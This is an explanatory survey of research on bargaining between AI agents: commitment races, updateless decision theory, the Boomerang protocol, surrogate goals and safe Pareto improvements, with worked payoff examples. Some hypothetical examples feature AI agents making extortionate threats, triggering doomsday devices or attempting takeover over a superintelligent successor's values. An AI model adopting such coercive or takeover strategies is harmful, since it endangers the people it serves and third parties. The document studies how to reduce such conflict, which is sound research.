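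Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless reasoning with Abram Demski, compares bargaining between capable systems to the game of Go. As a Go system improves, it gets closer to mastering the task of beating a human, because the difficulty of that task is fixed, but beating a copy of itself gets harder. Similarly, more capable bargainers may find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

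None of these writers thinks that war between AIs is inevitable. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than will accept extreme ones. Kokotajlo wrote in a later reply that evolution, culture or training usually gives real agents defences against exploitation, which makes bullying less rewarding. He was optimistic overall, but made the problem one of his main priorities.

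### Updatelessness as a commitment

Some people hoped that updateless decision theory (UDT) would make the race unnecessary. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in front of a player. On heads, they ask the player for $100. On tails, they give the player $1,000, but only if they predict the player would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450. CDT and EDT agents would want to commit to paying, but without a binding commitment they would refuse once they saw heads. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it seems to get the benefits of committing in advance without having to hurry.

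Kokotajlo describes going updateless as making many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at that moment. An agent that does so too early may be stuck with foolish commitments. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

Soto argues that updateless agents face a trade-off they can't fully escape. If Bob lets his move depend on Alice's, he can avoid a crash, but Alice can exploit this by daring. If he doesn't, Alice can't manipulate him, but he may crash into her. The better choice depends on how likely Bob thinks Alice is to yield. Two updateless agents that each expect the other to yield will both dare.

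Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this description but said the problem remained, because the earlier self still has to decide which later information should affect which actions, and agents with different initial beliefs will decide differently. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would converge on the same form of updatelessness or find it easy to coordinate.

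DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An agent might commit to a bad policy because it never thought of another fair way to divide the resource, and a suitable form of updatelessness could correct that. But if both agents deliberately ignore each other's demands to protect their bargaining positions, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves.

It is also unclear whether competition would favour updateless agents. Soto compares them to gamblers who stake everything on their initial beliefs, and who may not last as long as those who adapt. But adaptable agents may lose most of their resources to opponents that exploit them.

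### Two proposed remedies

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) deals with commitments made in ignorance. When an open-minded agent thinks of a possibility it had missed, it works out what prior probability it should have assigned to it, then follows the policy that would have looked best from the start.

In the main example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who foresees her policy and then moves first. A normal predictor swerves if she would answer daring with daring, and otherwise dares. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a stubborn policy earns her 5 against a normal predictor and a yielding one earns her 1, so she chooses to be stubborn. She then sees the predictor dare, and realises for the first time that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever she does. If her prior probability of facing a crazy predictor should have been *p*, the expected payoff was 5(1 − *p*) − 9*p*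 = 5 − 14*p* for stubbornness and 1 for yielding. She should now swerve if *p* is more than 2/7, or about 29%.

The drawback is that a normal predictor can foresee that she will change her mind. He dares in order to make her think of crazy predictors, so she swerves and gets 1 instead of 5. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent cannot always follow the policy that was best in advance and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. It favours following that policy, even though opponents will sometimes exploit the agent.

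Boomerang, a protocol from a research project that Clifton mentored, addresses the delay instead. Agents register their commitments in a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, each agent submits an encoded final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The encoding fixes the decision without revealing it. Only the agent that committed later may make its decision conditional on the earlier agent's decision.

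In the 60% game, suppose Alice registers her demand one second before Bob. Bob has time to see the clash and can submit the decision "withdraw unless Alice withdraws". If Alice keeps her commitment, she gets 60 and Bob gets 40, instead of both getting nothing. Another rule lets them replace this hasty result with one they both prefer.

Boomerang doesn't force Bob to withdraw, and he might refuse in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents can also commit outside the system, so Boomerang works only if outside commitments are harder to make or less credible. According to the proposal, the biggest challenge is adoption. An agent that already has an advantage in making commitments would have little reason to join, which is an argument for setting up such a system early.

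In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) start from the same kind of miscoordination, but their remedy is safe Pareto improvements.

### The 2026 bargaining model

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* treats commitment as a process rather than a single move. Each agent eventually chooses a program to bargain for it, and the program can be conditional. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept. Otherwise, it would accept no less than 50% and fight if they disagree. Bargaining begins at time *T*, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to.

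Before *T*, an agent can do three things. It can bind itself to a constraint on its eventual program, for example by handing its decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. It can open or close channels for learning about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare by thinking more or developing better ways to commit. An agent can therefore make a few cautious commitments early and leave the rest until it knows more.

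Closing a channel is like putting on the blindfold. Suppose Alice plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, expecting her to hear of it and adapt. Alice can remove his reason for doing so by refusing to listen, but Bob may then stop listening too.

The model assumes that only two agents interact, their commitments are fully credible, and neither has private information about its strength or aims. It leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. Unlike most game theory, it doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other. That seems more realistic for a first encounter between unfamiliar systems, but it means the model can't predict *q*.

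A follow-up, DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), gives a more precise reason why an agent might choose not to look. Suppose Bob can inspect Alice's program on a server before choosing his own. Alice may have told her program to demand more from anyone who looks first, because she thinks they probably plan to give in. Looking would then protect Bob from conflict but get him a worse deal. He might also consider a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but Alice's program could exploit that in the same way.

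Seven years after Kokotajlo's post, DiGiovanni writes that he knows of no public work that spells out this reasoning precisely. He rejects the claim that clashes are inevitable. He thinks whether Bob looks depends on Bob's values, his tolerance for risk and what he thinks would happen in a conflict. Alice may not learn much from Bob's smaller disputes about how he will act when far more is at stake.

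### What would favour each side

Experiments could test part of the dispute. A researcher could have pairs of AI agents play the 60% game with commitments they can't undo, vary the verification delay, and let each agent check without penalty whether the other has committed. Kokotajlo's argument would gain support if agents committed earlier when the advantage of going first was larger, and if they declined to check because knowing would weaken their position. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if agents refused greedy demands so often that committing early earned no more than waiting, and early commitments therefore disappeared.

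Copies of one model may agree on what is fair only because they had the same training, so pairing models from different developers would be a better test. If such pairs clashed less as both models became more capable, without any training in bargaining, that would count against DiGiovanni and Soto, while clashing just as often despite improving at everything else would support them. Researchers have begun to test whether language models keep their commitments. But the claim can't yet be tested for systems that can inspect each other's code and bind themselves permanently over very high stakes, because no such systems exist.

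A few clashes could happen without a race. In the mixed equilibrium of the 60% game, each agent locks in 20% of the time, so both lock in 4% of the time, even though their beliefs about each other are accurate. Clearer evidence of a race would be agents that keep locking in against opponents who lock in much more than 20% of the time, because the agents underestimate *q* or have chosen not to learn it.

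## What do surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements guarantee?

Boomerang is meant to stop agents from making commitments that clash. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are based on the assumption that agents will sometimes clash anyway, and are meant to make the clash less harmful without changing what anyone demands.

Suppose a company's AI agent is negotiating with a rival firm, which demands $60 and threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertisements if the agent refuses. The advertisements would cost the company $150 in lost sales. This is a default threat, because it would harm something the company already cares about. Before the talks, the company could give its agent a surrogate goal of stopping the rival from burning $100. The agent would care about this as much as about stopping the advertisements, though the company doesn't mind if the rival burns its own money.

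The rival can now make a surrogate threat to burn $100 unless the agent pays. Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 90% of the time, and the rival always carries out its threat if the agent refuses. The rival expects to gain 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = $44 from either threat. The company expects to lose 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 150 = $69 if the rival threatens to advertise, but only 0.9 × 60 = $54 if the rival threatens to burn money. The surrogate threat therefore saves the company $15 on average and leaves the rival no worse off.

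The company still pays $54 on average, because a surrogate goal doesn't make extortion less profitable. The surrogate goal helps only when the rival carries out its threat. The rival also has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat to the original one, since each is worth $44 to it. DiGiovanni therefore describes an agent that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original goal.

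### Making a surrogate goal work

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the first published account of Oesterheld's 2016 proposal was a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann, who also coined the term "surrogate goals" there. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres are so rare that the goal doesn't distract her from her others.

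The surrogate goal has to be separate from the original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder", a death threat would target both at once. Even if she chose the sphere, someone who wanted to raise the stakes might threaten her life as well. Baumann suggests a goal that can grow with the threat, such as caring more about larger spheres, so that the threatener could threaten a bigger sphere instead.

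The threatener also has to believe that Alice's goal is real. Once she has the goal, she has a reason to hide it, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. If the threatener doesn't believe her and threatens her life anyway, she responds as she would have before and is no worse off.

Baumann argues that the change should leave threats about as profitable as they were. If threats become more profitable, Alice will face more of them. If they become less profitable, threateners may punish her for adopting the goal by harming what she originally cared about.

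This balance is hard to strike when the threatener has private information. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem mathematically. Suppose the company doesn't know that the hostile advertisements would also bring the rival $30 of new business. The advertisements would then have a net cost to the rival of only $70, so threatening to run them is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 70 = $47, compared with $44 for threatening to burn money. The agent could make the surrogate threat more attractive to this rival by giving in to it 92% of the time, but then every other rival would also expect about $47 from threatening the company, instead of $44.

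Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently and rejected it. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* considers an AI system whose values include a meaningless worst outcome, the existence of a piece of paper with a certain code on it. An extortionist would threaten to produce the paper. If an error reversed the system's goals, it would fill the universe with such paper instead of creating whatever humans most want to avoid. The objection is that the system would realise that people threaten it with the paper only because it cares about the paper, and so would have a reason to leave that goal out of its successor.

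Baumann thinks this problem can be overcome. The agent could also care about keeping its modified values. An agent following updateless decision theory wouldn't need to modify its values, because it would take surrogate threats seriously if that was part of the best policy for its original goals.

### A formal definition

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) formalizes the idea and extends it beyond threats. In its main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each commission does better by raising an army, whatever the other does. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets a payoff of −3.

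The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will do, but they can agree to change the instructions they give them. They forbid both commissions from raising an army and tell them to treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as war. In each cell of the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs by default | Payoffs the commissions now pursue | Countries' payoffs now |
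|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions pursue the same payoffs as before, so they have the same reasons to demand or refrain. The only difference for the countries is that a clash is now worth 1 to each instead of −3. The commissions' artificial dislike of an unarmed clash works like a surrogate goal.

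In general, let Γ be the original game and Π(Γ) the outcome that the players' representatives would reach in it. Nobody needs to know this outcome or the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Let Γ′ be a game made from Γ by removing some actions and changing the payoffs the representatives pursue. Then Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty for every player *i*, where *u*ᵢ is that player's own original payoff. The SPI is strict if at least one player has some chance of doing better.

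The safety requirement for a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) rules out some agreements that would raise both players' average payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version of Chicken with two pure equilibria, worth (4, 0) and (0, 4), and another outcome worth (3, 3) that the representatives would never choose. If they reach each equilibrium half the time, both players average 2. Agreeing on (3, 3) would raise both averages to 3, but it isn't safe, because whichever player would have got 4 now gets 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no SPI can give both players an average of 3 in this game.

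DiGiovanni and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any change to the players' strategies that is sure to leave everyone at least as well off. In Clifton's example, two agents bargain exactly as before but replace any war between them with a simulated one.

### Two assumptions and the theorems that follow

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another. They need these assumptions to prove that a game is an SPI without predicting how anyone will play it.

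The first concerns strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if another action gives the player more, whatever everyone else does. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never play such actions, and that removing these actions from the game doesn't change how the representatives play. Removing one player's action may make another player's action strictly dominated, so this step can be applied repeatedly.

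The second assumption is that representatives play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure and no dominated actions. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. Rescaling means multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number and adding a constant.

In the desert example, the first assumption means that both commissions would arm by default, so they would choose only between demanding and refraining. The second means that they will make the same choice with the new instructions as they would have made without them. They will therefore clash under the new instructions exactly when they would otherwise have gone to war.

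The two assumptions are consistent with each other. To show this, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative has a book with one page for every possible game structure. To play a game, the representative removes the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left, and follows its advice. Such representatives satisfy both assumptions, whatever the book advises. The example doesn't show that real agents behave this way.

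According to one theorem, Γ′ is an SPI on Γ exactly when the possible outcomes of the two games can be linked so that every outcome in Γ′ is at least as good for every player as the outcome linked to it in Γ. Proving that Γ′ is an SPI therefore means finding these links and comparing the payoffs.

A second theorem concerns program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. For every SPI, some Nash equilibrium of the program game carries it out, as long as the default gives each player at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In the desert example, each country's program could follow the new instructions if the other's does too, and otherwise arm and demand the desert. A country that submitted a different program would then get at most 0, so neither country gains by deviating if it expected at least 0 from the default. The theorem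 doesn't show that agents would choose this equilibrium, because their choice also depends on what they believe about each other.

Some SPIs require only one player to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so Robot 2 restricts access, which slows both down. Each robot also chooses between two projects, and they do better if they choose the same one. By default, their owners get 2 and 4 if both robots choose the first project, or 4 and 2 if both choose the second.

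Robot 1's owner can forbid it to steal, while telling it to compare the projects as if the theft and the restrictions were still happening. Robot 2 then does better to allow free access, and the owners get 3 and 5, or 5 and 3. Both owners also gain if the robots choose different projects, and Robot 2's owner doesn't have to change anything.

Finding an SPI can be hard even if one exists. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one, using only their two assumptions, is NP-complete, even with two players. So a proposed SPI is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in every game. The search is manageable when only a few actions are left after removing the dominated ones.

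### Chicken with a way to concede

An agent that benefits from altered instructions has to prove that its representative follows them, which may mean letting others inspect the representative's reasoning. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify afterwards from the players' actions alone. Courts or the fear of losing a good reputation could enforce these commitments, and the players wouldn't need representatives.

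One method is a token game, in which each player secretly writes down a move and both reveal them at the same time. The moves have no effect of their own, but the players have agreed in advance what they will really do after each combination.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this works in Chicken if the drivers can also pay each other. The paper adds a third option for Column, Concede.

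| | Column swerves | Column dares | Column concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 8, 0 |
| Row dares | 5, 1 | −9, −9 | 8, 0 |

Column always gets more by swerving than by conceding, so by the first assumption Column never concedes. But conceding produces 8 points in total, while no other outcome produces more than 6. The drivers can use the extra points to improve the game for both of them. They agree to play this token game instead:

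| | Column writes Swerve | Column writes Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Row writes Swerve | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Row writes Dare | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

If Row writes Dare and Column writes Swerve, Column concedes and Row gives Column 3 of the 8 points, leaving them with 5 and 3. Row gives Column 4 points if both write Swerve, and 5 if only Column writes Dare. If both write Dare, a lottery decides the outcome: they really crash with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve. The average payoff is then (5/12) × (−9) + (7/12) × 3 = −2.

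Each payoff *v* in the original game, leaving out Concede, has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. The two games therefore have the same structure, and by the second assumption the drivers will play them the same way. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, while 3 rises to 4, 1 rises to 3, and −9 rises to −2. Neither driver does worse, whichever outcome they would have reached in the original game.

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver still dares one time in six, but now expects about 3.83 points instead of 2.67. The SPI makes a clash less harmful, but the drivers still clash one time in 36.

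The drivers' agreement has to keep some risk of a real crash. Suppose they instead agreed to receive 4 points each whenever both wrote Dare. Writing Dare would then be better whatever the other driver did, so both would write it and get 4. A driver who would have got 5 in the original game would lose a point, so the change would no longer be safe. The two countries could avoid war altogether because their commissions pursued artificial payoffs, but the drivers play for their own real payoffs, so a clash has to stay bad enough to preserve the structure of the game.

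### When a token game can help

Without Concede, payments can't produce an SPI in this game of Chicken. Every outcome except the crash is worth 6 points in total, the maximum available, so improving one for Row would make it worse for Column. Row's payoffs of 5 and 1 must therefore stay the same. A formula *mv* + *b* that keeps both fixed must have *m* = 1 and *b* = 0, so Row's crash payoff of −9 can't change either.

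Token games can work without payments if better outcomes exist that the players wouldn't reach by default. In the 2025 paper's example, two countries dispute a sea route. By default, each claims only the disputed part, using either its navy or diplomacy. If both use their navies, they fight a war worth −10 to each. If both claimed the whole route, one with its navy and the other by diplomacy, they would get 8 and −1, a higher total than any default outcome. They don't do this by default because either country would do better by claiming only the disputed part.

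A token game can choose among these outcomes by lottery so that each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. The payoffs of a one-sided naval claim, for example, change from (5, 0) to (5, 2). The paper lists the new payoff for war as −5.5, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with a 50/50 lottery between a real war and a diplomatic settlement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a computer can quickly decide whether a token game with lotteries offers an SPI. If players instead promise not to use certain actions, deciding whether any such promise would be an SPI is NP-complete. In a third kind of commitment, every player can credibly reveal what it would have done by default, and the players agree to replace bad outcomes with better ones. An SPI then exists whenever the default could lead to an outcome that the players could all have improved on. But players may find it difficult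 to reveal their default behavior credibly.

The 2026 paper also offers a solution for ordinary Chicken, in which the drivers sell a financial contract to an outsider. The drivers play a token game with the original payoffs. If both write Dare, they swerve instead of crashing and collect 3 points each, then pay 12 points each to whoever holds the contract. This leaves each with −9, as in a real crash. An outsider who expects them to play the mixed equilibrium should value the contract at 24/36, or 2/3 of a point. If the drivers sell it for that price and split the money, each gains 1/3 of a point whatever happens, which raises each driver's expected payoff from 2.67 to 3.

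This works only if the buyer can't influence the game and the drivers don't learn anything about each other from the price. Under these conditions, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a contract gives an SPI in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. The buyer could still end up worse off, since the contract is a bet.

The same reasoning can help someone choose a game for other people to play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) compares three versions of Chicken. The second removes a dominated action from the first, and the third replaces each payoff *x* in the second with 2*x* + 4. Under the two assumptions, people will play all three in the same way. Every outcome of the third is better for both players than the matching outcome of the first, so a friend of both players should choose the third over the first even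 without knowing which equilibrium they would reach.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also study how hard it is to draw such conclusions from a given set of assumptions linking games. In general the problem is co-NP-complete. One way of playing that fits the assumptions and leads to a worse outcome is enough to disprove a claimed improvement, but nobody knows a fast way to rule out every such case. But they prove that for most natural assumptions, including the two above, repeatedly applying a few simple rules finds every safe improvement that follows. One rule is that if the first game is linked to the second and the second to the third, then the first is linked to the third.

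### How often do SPIs exist?

Not every game has an SPI. To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3 to 9 actions per player, 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, removed the strictly dominated actions, and looked for the best SPI of each kind. They measured the gain as the increase in the players' total payoff, assuming all remaining outcomes were equally likely.

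| Kind of SPI | Games that have one | Average gain | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0% |
| Single outcome with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0% |
| Representatives with altered goals | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0% |
| Altered goals with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 1.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 2.6% |
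| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 33.0% |

In the first kind, the players agree on one outcome or lottery that is at least as good for both as anything they might have reached by default. With money burning, players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. This can make an SPI possible by keeping one player's payoffs unchanged while the other's improve.

Token games with payments are by far the most widely applicable. But in 71% of the games where they provide an SPI, only one player can gain, while the other ends up no worse off. An SPI that benefits both exists in about 13% of all games. A player who gains nothing may have little reason to take part.

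The average gains appear to include games without an SPI as zeros. If so, the average gain where an SPI exists is about 0.33 for token games with payments and 0.51 for plain token games, on a scale where the players' total payoff can be at most 2. Payments make SPIs much more common, but the additional SPIs tend to produce smaller gains.

The results also depend on what counts as an irrational action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld repeated the search assuming that players also avoid any action that does worse than some random mixture of other actions. The share of games with an SPI rose from 9.0% to 13.5% for plain token games, and from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments. The overall pattern was much the same when they drew payoffs from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one.

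If there are several safe Pareto improvements, the players may disagree about which to use. Payments increase what players can gain, but they also make these disagreements more common. With payments and token games, the players had different favourites in about 8% of all games. In those games, a player who accepted the other's favourite got on average only 9% of the most it could have gained. With altered goals and no payments, they disagreed in only 0.2% of games, and a player who accepted the other's favourite got 46% of that maximum.

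Random games are a fair way to compare methods, since each method is tested on the same 350,000 games, but they can't show how often a real dispute would have an SPI. Payoffs in a real dispute are related, because war harms both sides and a concession by one side usually benefits the other. The payoffs in the random games were drawn independently, so the figure of 46% could be too high or too low for wars, lawsuits or ransom demands. The calculations with payments also assume that players can transfer any amount without loss, which is unrealistic if the stakes are lives or territory.

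Treating all outcomes as equally likely can also distort the size of the gain. In Chicken with Concede, this assumption puts the chance of a clash at one in four and makes the token game worth 2.5 points to each driver. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of a clash is one in 36, and the token game is worth only about 1.17 points. A better estimate would use payoffs from actual disputes and evidence about how often they end badly.

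## Which assumptions about real agents do the guarantees need?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves every party at least as well off as the bargaining it replaces would, but the parties won't necessarily all agree to it. A party may expect to do even better by refusing, or by agreeing and then demanding more than it otherwise would have.

### Better than which alternative?

Oesterheld has pointed out what DiGiovanni calls the justification gap in the argument for SPIs. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, an SPI is better for everyone than the default way of playing, but the definition doesn't compare it with the players' other options.

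In the dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia over the desert, for example, an unarmed clash under the new instructions is really worth 1 to each country, although the commissions treat it as war. Aliceland's parliament might prefer to tell its commission always to demand the desert. Demanding gets Aliceland 1 instead of 0 if Bobbesia also demands the desert, and 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia refrains. So this instruction earns Aliceland one point more than the SPI whenever its commission would have held back.

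Bobbesia could protect itself by refusing to cooperate unless Aliceland gives exactly the agreed instructions. But Aliceland could get much the same result as departing from them by appointing more aggressive commissioners before the two countries compare instructions.

One solution Oesterheld discusses is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal before it considers other commitments. Once it cares about surrogate threats, it has a reason not to provoke them with reckless demands. An agent that sets its demands first lacks this reason, because it knows that surrogate threats would only harm something it doesn't yet care about.

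DiGiovanni and colleagues use another solution in their work on program games. They look for a change that improves on every way the parties might bargain. This avoids relying on a single default, but each agent still needs a reason to make the change.

### Three reasons to refuse

A 2026 post in the Center on Long-Term Risk's research catalogue discusses three reasons an agent might expect to do better by opting out: the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and disagreement about which SPI to use.

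The incentive to demand more is a form of moral hazard, like the tendency of insured people to take more risks. In the game where two agents can each lock in a demand for 60 out of 100, suppose each puts the probability that the other will lock in at 0.25. If conflict leaves them with nothing, each expects 45 from locking in and 47.5 from waiting, so both wait and get 50 each.

Suppose that an SPI makes conflict worth 20 to each of them. With the same beliefs, each expects 50 from locking in, so both lock in and get 20. The SPI is safe for any fixed pair of demands, since 20 is more than the zero they would get from conflict without it. But because the agents knew about the SPI when they chose their demands, both end up worse off than they would have been without it.

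Refusing an SPI may also make an agent look tough, while agreeing to one may make it look afraid of conflict. An opponent that rejects SPIs might then demand more from any agent willing to use them. DiGiovanni notes that agents may judge each other by such crude signs because they worry that responding to detailed information would let others exploit them.

Even if both parties want an SPI, they may want different ones. One country might accept only a lottery that matches its odds of winning a war, while the other insists on a fair coin toss. If neither gives way, they fight the war that either lottery would have prevented. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

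### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe conditions under which agents in a program game would avoid all three problems. Each agent can submit a renegotiation program, which contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the agent's program follows its default. If both programs renegotiate, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce together. If that outcome is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep the default outcome.

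In an example from DiGiovanni, agents A and B negotiate over what values to give a superintelligent successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% for its own and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so by default B triggers the device.

Suppose both agents submit renegotiation programs instead. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, but if they can't agree, both programs propose that each agent attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Since the proposals match, the agents fight without the devices.

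A can't lose by adding renegotiation to its program if B's program is already fixed and doesn't punish A for being willing to renegotiate. If both programs propose the same improvement, A gets an outcome at least as good as before. If B's program proposes a different improvement or doesn't renegotiate, A's outcome stays the same. This is true for every such program B might submit, so it holds whatever probabilities A assigns to them.

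DiGiovanni and colleagues use subjective equilibrium for this argument, so the agents don't need to reach a Nash equilibrium. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent's program is the best one given that agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. They also assume that an agent will renegotiate if it expects to do equally well whether or not it does.

### A floor under the payoffs

Simple renegotiation doesn't solve the selection problem, because both programs must propose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an outcome that is efficient (Pareto optimal) within the overlap.

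In the main example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If each assistant expects the other to give in to a firm demand, the first insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2, so the meeting never happens.

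Each principal's payoff floor is the least it could get in any efficient outcome. Slots 1 and 2 are efficient, so the floor is 1, which is what a principal gets if its assistant gives in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of floors the Pareto meet minimum. Slot 3 gives each principal exactly 1.

To reach the floor, the first assistant adds to its set the outcomes where the second principal gets exactly 1 and its own principal gets at least 1. The second assistant does the reverse, so the two sets overlap at slot 3. The first assistant's offer gives the second principal no more than accepting slot 1 would have. If the first assistant had offered an outcome worth 2 to the second principal, the second assistant would have had a reason to reject slot 1 and hold out for it.

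Each assistant's set of outcomes has to depend on the other's program. If the first assistant always offered slot 3, it might end up with slot 3 against an opponent that would have accepted slot 1. It should therefore add the extra outcomes only against programs that would otherwise leave it below the floor.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well after adding these outcomes. If all the agents add them, each is guaranteed at least its floor. The theorem holds for any number of agents. The guarantee can't exceed the floor, because agents with certain beliefs would be unwilling to offer anything better.

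In Chicken, the floor is 1 for each driver, compared with −9 for a crash. A lottery with a one-in-six chance of a crash can still meet this floor on average, since (1/6) × (−9) + (5/6) × 3 = 1. If two agents can split 100 units any way they like, each agent gets nothing in one of the efficient outcomes, so the floor is zero. The theorem then rules out a war that is worse for an agent than surrender, but allows one that leaves both with nothing.

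### What the theorem assumes about the agents

The theorem assumes that agents commit simultaneously and independently, so neither can influence the other by announcing its program first. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on this, but that it needs a more careful check. The model also assumes that an agent's beliefs about the other program don't depend on which program the agent itself submits. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) would break this assumption when bargaining with a near-copy, because its own choice of program would be evidence about the copy's choice.

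Each agent must also be certain that the other won't punish it for offering the fallback. Even a small doubt could make the offer not worthwhile. Suppose Alice expects conflict in 5% of her negotiations, and renegotiating would save her 20 points each time, for an average gain of 1 point per negotiation. If there is a 10% chance that her willingness to renegotiate will lead Bob to take an extra 15 points from her, her expected loss is 1.5 points. This is more than she expects to gain, so she should refuse to renegotiate.

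DiGiovanni argues that this certainty is reasonable when Alice offers the fallback only if Bob doesn't bargain harder against agents who offer it. If he did, he would lose the fallback, which was his reason for taking the risk.

The program in the 2024 paper makes the offer without this condition. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that this leaves the program open to exploitation. In the scheduling example, the second principal gets 1 whether its assistant accepts slot 1 or holds out and both sides fall back on slot 3. Holding out therefore risks nothing and might win slot 2, which is worth 3. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would fix the problem, but he hasn't yet confirmed this formally. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the flaw makes it harder to believe that real agents would satisfy them.

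Each agent also needs to verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. Bob may see that Alice's program demands 60% from him, but he also needs to know whether it would have demanded only 50% if he had refused to renegotiate. If he can't check, he may suspect that she is exploiting his willingness to renegotiate. Bob could check a short program by running it on different inputs, but a large neural network is much harder to check. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might make this easier. If Alice handed all her decisions to an AI with a surrogate goal, Bob might need to verify only the goal.

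DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the agents know one another's payoffs, that all programs finish running, and that every agent takes part in the program game. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the assumption about payoffs is unrealistic for most threats, because agents have private information. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect their approach to extend to private information, but leave this for future work.

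### Demands that rise in advance

Bob will want to know that Alice isn't demanding more because he has agreed to an SPI. DiGiovanni defines two ways to make this precise:

- An agent satisfies participation independence if its demands are the same as they would have been if the other party hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- An agent satisfies foreknowledge independence if its demands are the same as they would have been if it had known, before setting them, that the other party wouldn't take part.

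Suppose Alice's program demands 60% whether or not Bob takes part in an SPI. She chose 60% because she expected the SPI to soften any conflict, and would have chosen 50% if she had known that Bob would refuse. Her demand satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

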